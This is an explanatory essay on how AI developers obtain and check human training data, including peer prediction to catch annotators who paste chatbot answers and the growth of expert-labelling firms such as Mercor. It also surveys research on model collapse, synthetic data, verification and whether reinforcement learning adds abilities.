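3. For each comment that a worker labelled, the developer picks a random peer who labelled the same comment. The worker gains a point if the two labels match.
4. The developer then picks a comment at random from those in the same pile that the peer labelled. The worker loses a point if their label for the first comment matches the peer's label for this one.
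5. The worker's score is the average over all comments, with each pile weighted by its size.

With more than two possible labels, the developer first estimates from the data which pairs of labels should count as a match. In a large dataset the expected score within a pile is

P(labels match on the same comment) − P(labels match on different comments)

Suppose that 70% of the comments in the "toxic" pile are toxic and the other 30% only quote an insult to criticise it. A worker who copies the model calls all of them toxic. A careful peer calls 70% of them toxic, so the copier matches the peer 70% of the time, whether they label the same comment or different ones, and scores zero. Two careful workers who always recognise the quotations match every time on the same comment. On different comments they match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, so each scores 1 − 0.58 = 0.42.

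This example assumes that the copier's model gives the same labels as the developer's. Zhang and colleagues tested five models and found that copied labels usually kept some correlation with people's labels, even when the copier and the developer used the same model. But in that case, two people's labels still had more in common than a person's and a model's. That difference is enough to discourage workers from simply pasting a model's answers, but not to stop them from doing the task, looking at the model's answer and blending the two, which can in some cases score higher than honest work.

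To test the detection method, Zhang and colleagues replaced some workers in real datasets with simulated cheats, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or mostly gave the most common label. On comparisons of chatbot answers, the type of data used to train reward models, the method ranked a real worker above a cheat 85% of the time, while none of four alternatives exceeded 70%. On labels for hateful, offensive and toxic comments, it beat the best alternative by only one or two percentage points. Real cheats may also behave less predictably than simulated ones.

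The score measures what a worker adds to the model, not the worker's honesty. If every comment in the "toxic" pile really were toxic, careful workers would label them all toxic and also score zero. As a model gets better at a task, there are fewer questions where an honest human label is worth paying for.

### From cheap labels to expert work

Developers have responded by hiring lawyers, doctors and people with doctorates to grade answers, write rubrics and build practice tasks. A practice task may be a simulated office program in which the model has to complete a job, along with a way to score the result. If the scoring is automated, experts only need to build the task once. Users also give feedback for free, but developers can't select them for particular expertise, such as cardiology.

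An error in an expert's rubric matters more than an error in a single comparison because it affects every attempt the rubric scores, rather than one training example among thousands. If only one expert wrote the rubric, nobody else's independent judgment averages the error out. An expert who lets a chatbot draft the rubric may also miss what the chatbot misses. Skalnes and colleagues found that improving answers to satisfy model-written rubrics did little to satisfy the experts' own rubrics.

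Spending on this work has grown quickly. Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% came from companies that build foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Sacra's *Mercor*, a profile for investors, puts annualised revenue at $3 billion by the end of October 2026, up from $760 million at the end of 2025. The Information also reported on Handshake, a competitor that began as a job site for graduates. Its AI-training revenue rose from an annual rate of $550 million in January to nearly $1 billion, and had been at most $10 million a year earlier.

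Mercor's experts receive 60% to 70% of its gross revenue, which is what customers pay before the company pays its experts. Their share for the first half of 2026 comes to roughly $370 million to $430 million. Mercor has reported average pay above $85 an hour, so that would cover at most about five million hours of work.

This growth could mean that models still need people, and need them more as they improve. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, writes that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models become more capable. Brendan Foody runs Mercor and was announcing $750 million of new investment, so he was also promoting his company. Reboot's *Training LLMs On My Loved Ones' Data*, whose writer trains models on mathematical problems and has less to gain from the claim, traces even machine-written training data back to human experts. However,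 the human origin of this data does not show how much human work the next models will require.

On the other reading, developers need people only for tasks that models cannot yet do reliably. Once a model can do a task reliably, developers stop paying for help with it and pay for help with something harder.

Spending on human work could rise steeply even if each model needed no more human help than the one before. Experts cost more per hour than crowd workers, and the number of buyers is growing. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to sell to Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Competing developers also keep their data private, so several of them may pay people to teach their models the same thing. A better test would be whether developers stop buying work on a task once models can do it,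 but total revenue does not show this.

The change in what developers buy supports the moving-edge explanation. A developer that mainly needed more human judgment of any kind would have little reason to pay a lawyer's rate for it. According to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, Mercor expects foundation-model companies to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030. It expects most of the rest to come from start-ups and large companies that want models adapted to their own work. The article adds that some researchers think practice environments could replace part of human feedback. In July 2026, Mercor bought a company that designs such environments.

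What experts can add does not necessarily shrink, however, because the world changes and developers have to buy some expertise again. Sacra notes that banks and law firms are unlikely to share their internal methods with AI developers, and that Mercor gives developers access to these firms' former employees instead. A former banker can explain how their bank assessed loans up to the day they left. If the bank changes its method the following year, the developer has to find someone who left after the change.

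Hidden copying would also do the most damage at the edge of the model's abilities, where its answers are least reliable. Peer prediction would be of limited help there because it needs several people to answer the same questions, and a developer may struggle to find even two people who can do the most specialised work.

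## What happens when models are trained on the output of earlier models?

The output of earlier models enters the training data of later ones through machine-written web pages and through chatbot answers that annotators submit as their own. Developers also add it deliberately as synthetic data. Every model makes some errors, and model collapse can follow if each successor learns them and adds its own. How much these errors accumulate depends mainly on how much human text stays in the training data.

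### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

The simplest example involves no language at all. Suppose the heights in a population follow a bell curve. A researcher measures 100 people, fits a bell curve to the measurements, draws 100 imaginary heights from the fitted curve, fits a new curve to those, and carries on. A bell curve has two parameters: the mean, which is its centre, and the variance, which measures how widely the values spread. The usual maximum-likelihood method sets the variance to the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so with n samples the estimate is on average too small by a factor of 1 − 1/n. After t generations the expected variance is

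E[σ²_t] = (1 − 1/n)^t × σ²_0

With 100 samples it falls by 1% a generation, to about 37% of the original after 100 generations.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects this bias, but *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that the variance in a single run still approaches zero as the generations continue. The average variance across runs stays constant, but only because a few runs in which the curve becomes very wide offset the many in which it narrows. In a typical run with 100 samples per generation, the variance drops to about 36% of its starting value after 100 generations. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that collapse should be judged by what probably happens in a single run, because nobody can afford to train a long sequence of large language models many times and average the results.

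Shumailov and colleagues distinguish three kinds of error. The bell curve example involves only the first, which comes from finite samples and shrinks as samples grow. Larger samples don't reduce the other two. A model may be too simple for its data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to a population with two separate peaks, or the training procedure may fail to find the best version of the model.

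Rare content disappears first because a finite sample can miss it. Suppose one page in 1,000 mentions a disease, and a model that reproduces this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 new pages. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. If none does, a model trained only on those pages has no example to learn from, and neither do later models trained only on its output. A subject that appears on one page in ten has almost no chance of disappearing in one generation.

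With a billion samples instead of 100, the bell curve would need about a billion generations to lose as much of its expected variance. But a larger dataset contains more things that appear only once, and each has the same 37% chance of dropping out in the next generation. A model can therefore lose rare facts while its average performance hardly changes.

### A language model trained on its own text

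Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They first fine-tuned it on a collection of Wikipedia articles. Then they cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write 64 more tokens after each block, producing a synthetic dataset as large as the original. The next model trained on that dataset and produced another, and so on for nine generations. They ran the sequence five times.

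Shumailov and colleagues scored each generation on real Wikipedia text by its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles had reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations trained only on synthetic text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. In a second set of runs, each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, and performance declined only slightly, with plotted perplexities between about 32 and 42. These runs also made twice as many passes over the data, so the 10% of human text may not explain the whole difference.

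Later models generated a larger share of sentences to which the first model would have assigned a very high probability, but also a growing number of strange passages that it would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church builders, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Discouraging repetition did not help, and perplexity doubled compared with the original.

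The experiment shows that collapse can happen within a few generations, but its design made collapse more likely. The models generated text by beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so discards unusual wording. The models were also tiny by current standards. In the main runs, synthetic text entirely replaced the human articles, which no developer has a reason to do.

### Replacing data or accumulating it

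New web pages do not replace old ones, and developers keep copies of the data they collect. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) therefore compared replacement with accumulation, in which each model trains on the original data plus the output of every earlier model.

They calculated the difference exactly for linear regression, which predicts an output as a weighted sum of some inputs. The first model learns from T real examples with d inputs each, and the outputs contain random noise with variance σ². Its expected error is E₁ = σ²d / (T − d − 1). Every later model learns from outputs that earlier models generated, with new noise added. The error of the nth model is then

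- with replacement: E_n = E₁ × n
- with accumulation: E_n = E₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which always stays below E₁ × π²/6, or about 1.645 × E₁

When each new batch of model output replaces the earlier training data, each model keeps all of the previous model's error and adds the full error from its own batch. When the batches accumulate, the nth batch is only 1/n of the training data, so its noise moves the model only 1/n as far. Because the error is a squared distance, the nth batch adds only 1/n² as much error as the first batch did.

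A developer might also discard the old data but generate a larger synthetic dataset each time, so that the nth model trains on n times as many examples as the first. The error then grows as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, slowly but without limit. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's.

| Generation | Data replaced | Replaced by ever larger synthetic sets | Data accumulated | Human share of the accumulated data |
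|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 | 10% |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.635 | 1% |

If the first model's error is 0.02, the hundredth model's is 2 when new data replace the old and about 0.033 when the data accumulate. Human data make up only 1% of the accumulated set by then, but they and the early batches still keep the model near its starting point. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the limit to a wider family of statistical models.

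Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same contrast in language models with 9 to 125 million parameters. Over five generations, the error on test stories rose when synthetic stories replaced the originals, but stayed level or fell when synthetic stories were added to the originals. The "real" data were children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written, so the experiment measured drift from the original data rather than from human writing. In an experiment with photographs of faces, accumulating data slowed the rise in error but did not stop it. The generated faces kept broad features such as gender but lost details such as glasses.

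Full accumulation also takes a lot of computation, because the hundredth model has to process 100 times as much data as the first. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) kept all the data but trained each model on a random sample of fixed size. They tried this on bell curves, regression and language models, including a Google model with 2 billion parameters. Error on real data rose faster than with full accumulation but more slowly than with replacement. The 2024 version of the study reports that the loss appears to plateau, whereas the 2025 conference version reports "slow and gradual" degradation. That is more worrying over many generations, because the human share of each sample keeps falling towards zero.

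### A steady supply of human data

All these experiments start with one batch of data and never receive another. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, analyse a simple next-word model that gets some fresh human text in every generation. A share α of each new training set comes from people and the rest from the latest model, and nobody labels which is which. If the training sets are large and stay the same size, the error settles at about

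R = R₀ / (1 − (1 − α)²)

where R₀ is the error of a model trained on human text alone. With half the data from people, the error is a third higher than R₀. With 10% it is about five times R₀, and with 1% about fifty times. If the training sets keep growing, however, the error eventually falls to zero for any constant human share, however small. Accumulating old data cannot achieve this. It limits the damage, but no later model becomes better than the first.

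Other theoretical results require more human data. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) finds that a model stays close to the original only if developers limit how much synthetic text they mix in. Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, measure the distance between models in a way that gives proper weight to rare outputs, and conclude that earlier work underestimated the human data needed. In one of their examples, the ratio of human to synthetic data has to grow faster than the number of possible outputs to the power of 2.5. No developer could meet this condition for a language model, because it has too many possible outputs. Meeting the condition guarantees stability, but training may well remain stable with far less human data.

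### Why researchers disagree about whether models collapse

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict the work on accumulation. They also studied linear regression, but with a constant share of synthetic data in a training set that grows without limit. In a very large training set, the synthetic data add an error of about

p² × D

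where p is the synthetic share and D measures how far the synthetic data depart from the real relationship. More data cannot remove this error as long as p stays the same. They conclude that even 1% of synthetic data can cause collapse, by which they mean that larger training sets stop improving the model. *Context Collapse* (2026), a survey, gives their figure as 0.1%. The exact number matters little, because the formula contains no threshold and any constant share leaves some error behind.

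The size of that error matters more. At a share of 1%, it is a ten-thousandth of D. Suppose D is 1, and a model trained on n human examples has an error of 100/n. With 10,000 examples, the ordinary error is 0.01, and the synthetic data make it only 1% worse. With 100 million examples, the ordinary error is 0.000001, and the synthetic data make the total about a hundred times larger. So a small synthetic share does little harm to a small project but could waste much of the money spent on a very large one. Dohmatob and colleagues also find that the harm tends to be greater for larger models, although beyond a certain size the effect may reverse.

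This result is compatible with the one on accumulation, where extra data also stopped helping. In the regression by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, the hundredth model trains on 100 times as much data as the first but is still 63.5% less accurate. They call this avoiding collapse because the error has an upper limit, while Dohmatob and colleagues would call it collapse because the extra data bring no improvement.

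*Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) identifies eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Three define it as a rise in average error, whether catastrophic, of any size, or without limit. The others define it as shrinking variety, a lower return on extra data, the loss or blurring of whole categories, the loss of rare content, or the appearance of content unlike anything in the human data. In one experiment with generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it reported a collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same plot as evidence that accumulating data prevents collapse.

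The definition of collapse can also shift within a single paper. Shumailov and colleagues define early collapse as the loss of rare content. But the bell curve in their proof moves ever further from the original because its mean drifts, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out, not because its rare values disappear. With 100 samples per generation and an unbiased variance estimate, the mean's expected squared error after 100 generations equals the original variance.

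Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the catastrophic scenarios rest on unrealistic assumptions, above all that developers throw away their old data. Several of these researchers had also worked on the accumulation studies, so they are partly defending their own results, but they still accept that the loss of rare content is a real danger. Once the definitions are clear, researchers on both sides agree that purely synthetic training degrades models over many generations and that keeping the human data prevents the worst of the damage. It is still unclear how much rare content is lost when training sets mix human and synthetic data, and average error is a poor measure of that loss.

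### Models that learn from each other

The web contains text from many different models, so a new model rarely trains only on its own predecessor's output. In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) started with two copies of the same pretrained model. One model's private data was science questions and the other's was school mathematics problems, and both also trained on the same books. In each generation, both models added new text to a common pool, then trained on text from that pool.

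In the runs with Llama 3.2 1B, a Meta model with 1 billion parameters, the exchange helped as long as half of each training set was human-written. After 15 generations, the science model's loss on mathematics had fallen from 2.0 to 1.4, and the mathematics model's loss on science from 3.7 to 3.0. Each model's loss on its own subject rose by only about 0.1. Without any exchange, each model became worse at the other's subject. When they trained only on synthetic text, both still improved at the other's subject, but the mathematics model's loss on mathematics rose from 1.2 to 1.9.

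The gain came from human knowledge that one developer had and the other lacked. The science model's output gave the mathematics model indirect access to the science questions. The exchange spread this knowledge without adding to it. It also made the models' answers more alike. On a measure where identical answers score 1, similarity rose from 0.73 to 0.88 on science questions and from 0.88 to 0.93 on mathematics, whereas without the exchange it fell on both. If models also come to share their errors, agreement between them becomes weaker evidence that an answer is right, as it does among annotators who paste from the same chatbot.

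When models train on each other's output, whether they stay accurate depends on where their data originally come from. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent the models as points and draw an arrow from each model to those that train on its output. A source that never changes, such as an archive of human text, has no incoming arrows. In their analysis, a model collapses if it learns, directly or through others, from a model that can't be reached from such a source by following the arrows.

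One example has two stable sources and four models. The first model learns from both sources, and the second learns only from the first model's output. Both remain accurate, although the second never trains on human text. The third model learns only from itself and collapses. The fourth learns from a stable source and from the third model, and it collapses too. By this analysis, good data does not protect a model from collapse if its developer also keeps adding text from a model that no longer learns from human sources, even indirectly. On the web, a developer usually cannot tell which model wrote a page, let alone what that model trained on.

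### Languages with little text

Rare content includes entire languages. *Position: The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2026) argues that languages with few speakers or little written material will suffer from collapse first. Five million generated pages would make up a third of all text in a language with ten million human pages, but only 0.05% in a language with ten billion. Generating text is becoming cheap everywhere, while collecting and checking human text remains expensive. Communities with little money may have to publish machine-written text to keep their language visible in training data, which would degrade the small supply of text they have.

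The argument is plausible, but the evidence is thin. In a test they call preliminary, Jarvis and colleagues had GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, score sentences in several languages and then added a few thousand generated samples for each. Scores tended to shift more for languages that were harder for GPT-2. But the largest shifts were in Swedish and Polish, which have plenty of written material. GPT-2 learned mainly from English, so even a widely written language may be unfamiliar to it.

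Counts of machine-written pages do not yet support the prediction either. Visokay and colleagues found a higher machine-written share among English-only pages than across all languages, but their figures for other languages are less certain, and an average across languages is a poor measure of the smallest ones. Schaeffer and colleagues suggested that developers might train trillions of models before noticing a collapse. Jarvis and colleagues replied that this assumes abundant data, which many languages lack.

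Jarvis and colleagues also discuss the more hopeful possibility that repeated training might remove random errors from text and preserve what is consistently true. Similarly, in experiments where people learn an artificial language from earlier learners, the language becomes more regular and easier to learn with each generation. But the language can also stop distinguishing between similar things, unless something reintroduces the lost words.

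### Synthetic text in practice

Developers have trained models on large amounts of synthetic text without the breakdown that Shumailov and colleagues observed. NVIDIA included machine-written versions of web pages in the pretraining data for Nemotron 3 Ultra. Microsoft has used synthetic text in its Phi models since 2023. According to an overview by Vu and colleagues, Microsoft trained Phi-1.5 and Phi-2 on generated textbooks, program code and posts from Stack Overflow, and Phi-3 on public web data and synthetic text. The overview also shows that the makers of the Llama, GPT and Phi models reused old sources and added new ones, which is closer to accumulation than to replacement. Most companies stopped publishing such details after 2023, so there is less evidence about current models.

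The controlled experiments by Kang and colleagues, described earlier, are consistent with this, though synthetic text sped up learning only when mixed with natural text. In a smaller experiment, Kazdan and colleagues found that synthetic data reduced error when human data were scarce but increased it when human data were plentiful.

Synthetic text can help a model even though, in theory, it adds error. In the theory, error means failing to reproduce the original data faithfully, but developers want a model that answers questions well, not a faithful copy of the web. Replacing a garbled forum post with a clear explanation serves that purpose, even though it makes the training data less like the web. Developers also test and filter much of their synthetic text before using it, whereas the simple theoretical models include all of it.

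Rephrased text also starts from a human document each time, so its source is stable. The fully synthetic corpus from PleIAs likewise began with Wikipedia articles. Both are usually only one or two steps away from human writing, while the damage predicted by the theory builds up over many steps. Even under full replacement, the regression error only doubles by the second generation. The success of synthetic data so far is therefore good evidence that a few generations of careful use do no great harm, but weaker evidence about the tenth generation.

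These experiments also provide little evidence about machine-written pages on the open web, which nobody has selected or checked for training. None of them ran a direct test, which would involve training identical models on web crawls from different years, with the same filters and the same number of tokens. Researchers would have to test the models on subjects that all the crawls cover, because a model trained on a newer crawl could score better just by having newer information. They would also need to test rare facts separately, because the average score on common questions could stay level while knowledge of unusual subjects declined.

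### Archives, old books and detectors

The simplest safeguard is to keep text from before chatbots became common and include it in every later training set. Shumailov and colleagues see a "first mover advantage" for companies that collected the web early. That advantage is limited, because public archives such as Common Crawl also hold pages from before ChatGPT. A developer who can train on only a fixed amount of text would have to reserve a constant share for the older text, because its share of a random sample from all accumulated text would shrink as machine-written pages multiply.

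Printed books from before 2022 are another source. A web page may have no date or a false one, but a physical copy is good evidence of when its text existed. Developers can buy and scan second-hand copies, although this costs more per token than downloading web pages, and copyright may restrict how they use the scans. Books also cover some specialised subjects in more depth than the web. Neither these books nor web archives contain later discoveries.

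For newer text, developers can try to remove machine-written pages with a detector. Let h be the share of pages that people wrote, and let s and e again be the fractions of machine-written and human pages that the detector flags. Bakshi and Chakraborty's analysis gives the human share among the remaining pages as

h' = h(1 − e) / (h(1 − e) + (1 − h)(1 − s))

Filtering would raise the human share to about 87%, given the earlier figures for the Pew Research Center's recent English pages and its detector (h = 65%, e = 1%, s = 72%). If each generation trained on such a mixture, with its predecessor producing the machine-written part, Bakshi and Chakraborty's formula for constant training sets would give an error 2% higher than training on human text alone, compared with 14% higher without the filter. In other languages, where the detector caught only 36% of machine-written pages, the same calculation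 gives a human share of about 74%.

A detector can have a low average rate of false alarms and still cause serious losses. Jarvis and colleagues warn that detectors may mistake rare but authentic language for machine output, and so remove the text that collapse threatens most. Simpler filters have already had a similar effect. The filter for one widely used web dataset removed every page that contained any of about 400 offensive words, including pages on which minorities had reclaimed those words. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that AI developers share information about which text their models have produced, which would reduce the need to guess from wording. Competitors would have to cooperate, as would anyone who runs an open model on their own computer.

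Detection also becomes harder as models improve. Bakshi and Chakraborty note that even the best possible detector's error rates on human and machine text must add up to at least 1 − V, where V is the statistical distance between the two kinds of text. V is 1 when they never overlap and 0 when they are identical, in which case no detector can do better than guessing. This is a problem because detectors respond mostly to style, and a model can learn to write like a person long before it gets rare facts right. Machine text that matched human text in every respect, including its facts, would do no damage as training data.

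## Can a model go beyond the people it learned from without new observations?

Keeping human text in the training data can stop models from getting worse from one generation to the next, but it does not explain how a model could come to know more than the people who wrote the text. In 2026, models proved mathematical results that nobody had known. A theorem of information theory allows this kind of improvement, although it first appears to rule it out.

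### The argument that it cannot

Let W be a fact about the world, such as whether a new drug damages the liver. Let X be all the text a model trains on, and let Y be anything a computer produces from X, whether that is a model, the model's answers or a second model trained on those answers. The computation may use random numbers, as long as they have nothing to do with W. By the data processing inequality,

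I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X)

Here I(W; X) is the mutual information between W and X, the average number of bits by which reading X reduces uncertainty about W. The proof relies on Y depending on W only through X, which means that someone who has already read X learns nothing more about W from Y. X and Y together therefore contain exactly as much information about W as X does. Y alone cannot contain more than both together, so it cannot contain more than X.

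Suppose the published evidence supports a 50% chance that a drug harms the liver. Even if a model wrote a million pages about the drug from that evidence, an ideal reader of all of them should still put the chance at 50%. Changing that estimate would require someone to examine patients.

No training method gets around this limit. But X is everything in the training data, not what any one person knows. If one paper reports that the drug blocks an enzyme, and a paper in another field reports that people without this enzyme develop liver damage, X contains a warning that the drug may harm the liver, even if nobody has read both papers. A model that connects them goes beyond both sets of researchers without adding any information to what they published.

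Mutual information also assumes a reader who can work out every consequence of a text without effort. A mathematical proof gives such a reader no new information, because the axioms already imply the theorem. A proof can still teach people and models something, because working out those consequences takes them effort.

Finally, the inequality applies only if nothing besides X enters the computation. If a checker with verdicts V also takes part, the limit becomes

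I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X) + I(W; V | X)

where the last term is what the verdicts add for someone who already has the text. A yes-or-no verdict adds at most one bit. A laboratory test of the drug can add information about the liver because its result was not in the text. A proof checker adds none, since its verdict follows from the proof and the rules of logic, but it can save an enormous amount of searching.

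### What a learner with limited computation can extract

A computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers in a fraction of a second, but no known method lets an ordinary computer recover the primes from the product in a reasonable time. The product determines the primes, so in classical information theory, telling them to someone who has the product provides no information, even though that person had no known practical way to find them.

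Finzi, Kolter, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure that takes limited computation into account. They consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit, and choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))]

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to record the data using the program's predictions. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with that time limit can extract from the data, and the second is the amount of information that still looks random to that learner. No fast program can distinguish the output of a good pseudorandom number generator from random data, so the output has almost no epiplexity, even though a very short program produced it.

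On this measure, computation can create something to learn. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of a simulator that generates market crises. The simulator may be deterministic, in which case its output adds no information to the code and starting values. A risk model given only the simulated prices can still learn from them how crises unfold. If it also receives the code, the epiplexity of the prices may fall sharply, because the code already describes their structure.

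The order of the data matters too. A learner that sees the two primes first can easily learn to predict their product. If it sees the product first, it has to factor it to predict the primes, which no one knows how to do quickly when the primes are large. In classical information theory, the data contains the same amount of information in either order.

Epiplexity explains why synthetic data can teach a model something, but it measures how much structure the data has, not whether the data is true. Data from a simulator built on a mistaken theory of crises could have just as much epiplexity as data from an accurate simulator. To gain knowledge its sources lacked, and not just new patterns, a model also needs some way to favour correct outputs over incorrect ones.

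### Averaging out mistakes

Taking a vote is a cheap way to do this. If three independent sources are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

With eleven such sources, the figure is about 92%. Voting helps only when sources are right more often than not. If three sources are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35% of the time. Voting also helps much less when sources make the same errors, as annotators do when they paste from the same chatbot.

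In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained small language models on records of online chess games by players below a rating limit. With a limit of 1000 or 1300, the models reached a rating of around 1500, above everyone in their training data. A model trained with a limit of 1500 did not surpass the players it learned from.

The models had no explicit vote. A model trained on many players assigns each possible move a probability p, which roughly reflects how often players chose it in similar positions. Lowering a setting called the temperature, τ, makes the model favour the likeliest moves, because the probability of move i becomes

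p_i^(1/τ) / Σ_j p_j^(1/τ)

Suppose 40% of players find the best move and the rest divide equally among three blunders. At a temperature of 1, the model plays the best move 40% of the time, matching the players it learned from. That rises to 57% at a temperature of 0.5 and about 84% at 0.25, and approaches 100% as the temperature nears zero. This works whenever the best move is more common than any single mistake, even if most players miss it.

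Lowering the temperature works only if players make different mistakes and the best move is usually the most popular. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure at 1500 to a lack of variety in the data. If nearly every player misjudges a type of position, a lower temperature makes the model repeat that mistake more consistently.

Favouring the most common answer can also remove knowledge, such as a rare side effect that only one physician in a hundred has noticed. Averaging therefore improves a model most on questions that many people have answered slightly wrong in different ways, and does little for questions that only a few people have answered correctly. Human text is hardest to replace for that second group of questions.

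### Generate, check, retrain

A verifier can keep a rare correct answer that a vote would discard. Usually, a model produces many answers to each question, a verifier rejects those that fail a test, and the developer trains the model on the rest. The developer then repeats the process with the improved model.

The verifier need not be perfect. Let p be the share of generated answers that are wrong, and suppose the verifier accepts a fraction φ of the correct answers and a fraction ψ of the wrong ones. Correct answers outnumber wrong ones in the accepted set if

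(1 − p) × φ > p × ψ

If 60% of the answers are wrong and the verifier accepts 90% of the correct ones but only 30% of the wrong ones, two-thirds of the accepted answers are correct. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng et al., 2025) studied a simplified problem with two categories and found that, with enough data, a model trained on the accepted answers approaches the best possible accuracy if most of those answers are correct, and fails if most are wrong. According to *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, an overview by Sheen and Zhou (2026), models trained on a verified subset of synthetic data can do much better than models trained on unverified synthetic data. In some experiments, they also outperformed models trained on a full human-written dataset.

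Sheen and Zhou analyse the case of a perfect verifier that reveals very little. A regression model with d inputs learns from n human examples, then generates answers with random noise of size σ added. The verifier accepts an answer if it lies within δ of the truth, but it never reveals the truth itself. After retraining on the accepted answers, the error inherited from the original model is of the order

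(d/n) × min(1, (δ/σ)⁴)

If a model gives almost the same answer every time, it gets almost the same verdict every time, and the verdicts don't show where a better answer lies. If noise makes its answers vary, the accepted ones cluster on the side nearer the truth. With noise twice the size of the tolerance, the inherited error falls to roughly a sixteenth of what it was. But more noise also means more rejected answers, so a moderate amount works best. If the tolerance is small enough relative to the noise, the inherited error shrinks by a constant factor each round. All the new information comes from the verdicts, with no further human answers.

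However, making the check too strict can increase the error when the developer updates only some of the model's parameters, a common way to save computation. Tightening the check reduces the error at first, but eventually too few answers remain for the model to learn from.

An imperfect verifier also limits how much the model can improve. Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, found that repeated training moves a model towards what the verifier treats as correct. Early gains can therefore level off or reverse. Suppose the true value of some quantity is 10, the model's estimate is 14, and the verifier accepts anything between 10 and 12. Training on the accepted answers moves the estimate towards 11, a large improvement. But an estimate that started at 10.2 would also move towards 11 and become less accurate.

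*Escaping Collapse*, by Amin and colleagues (2026), seems more optimistic. It builds on boosting, a method that combines many rules, each only slightly better than guessing, into an accurate one. Amin and colleagues found that weak outside data can keep a model improving if developers select it well and concentrate it on the examples the model still gets wrong. The two results are easier to reconcile if "the verifier's level" refers to its consistent errors rather than its average accuracy, because random errors tend to cancel out over many examples, while consistent ones push the model in the same direction every round.

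The choice of questions also matters. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimated which school mathematics skills a model had mastered. After training on accumulated synthetic data, the model improved at some of its stronger skills, such as solving problems about money, and got worse at weak ones, such as algebra.

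They then aimed new questions at the model's weaknesses and kept those on which its plausible answers disagreed moderately. When the answers all agree, the question is probably too easy or the model is confidently wrong, and when they disagree wildly, the question may be beyond what this training can teach. On four reasoning tests, this raised the average score of a 4-billion-parameter model from 71.1% to 72.9%, compared with 71.9% for training on human data. The gains are small, and the model did not improve entirely by itself, since it learned from answers that a stronger outside model had checked and standardised.

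### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses the same ingredients, but the model keeps changing as it practises. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, argued that it mostly makes models more reliable at things they could already do. They compared trained models with their base models, the versions before this training, and let both try each problem many times. If a model solves a problem with probability q on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

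1 − (1 − q)^k

The trained models did better than the base models on a single attempt, but when both were given very many attempts, the base models caught up and often solved more problems in total. The researchers found this in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning.

A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. After training, it solves four-fifths of the problems 90% of the time and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 72% and the base model 2%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solves 99% of the problems and the trained model 80%. Training made the model far more useful but removed its rare successes on the remaining fifth of the problems.

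One objection is that mathematics tests often ask for a single number, which a model can reach by faulty reasoning if it tries hundreds of times. Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt only if the reasoning was also correct, and the trained models then kept an advantage. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, objected that most experiments had stopped too early. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for much longer and on more varied tasks. It learned to solve some problems that its base model had failed on every attempt, and it improved most where the base model had been weakest.

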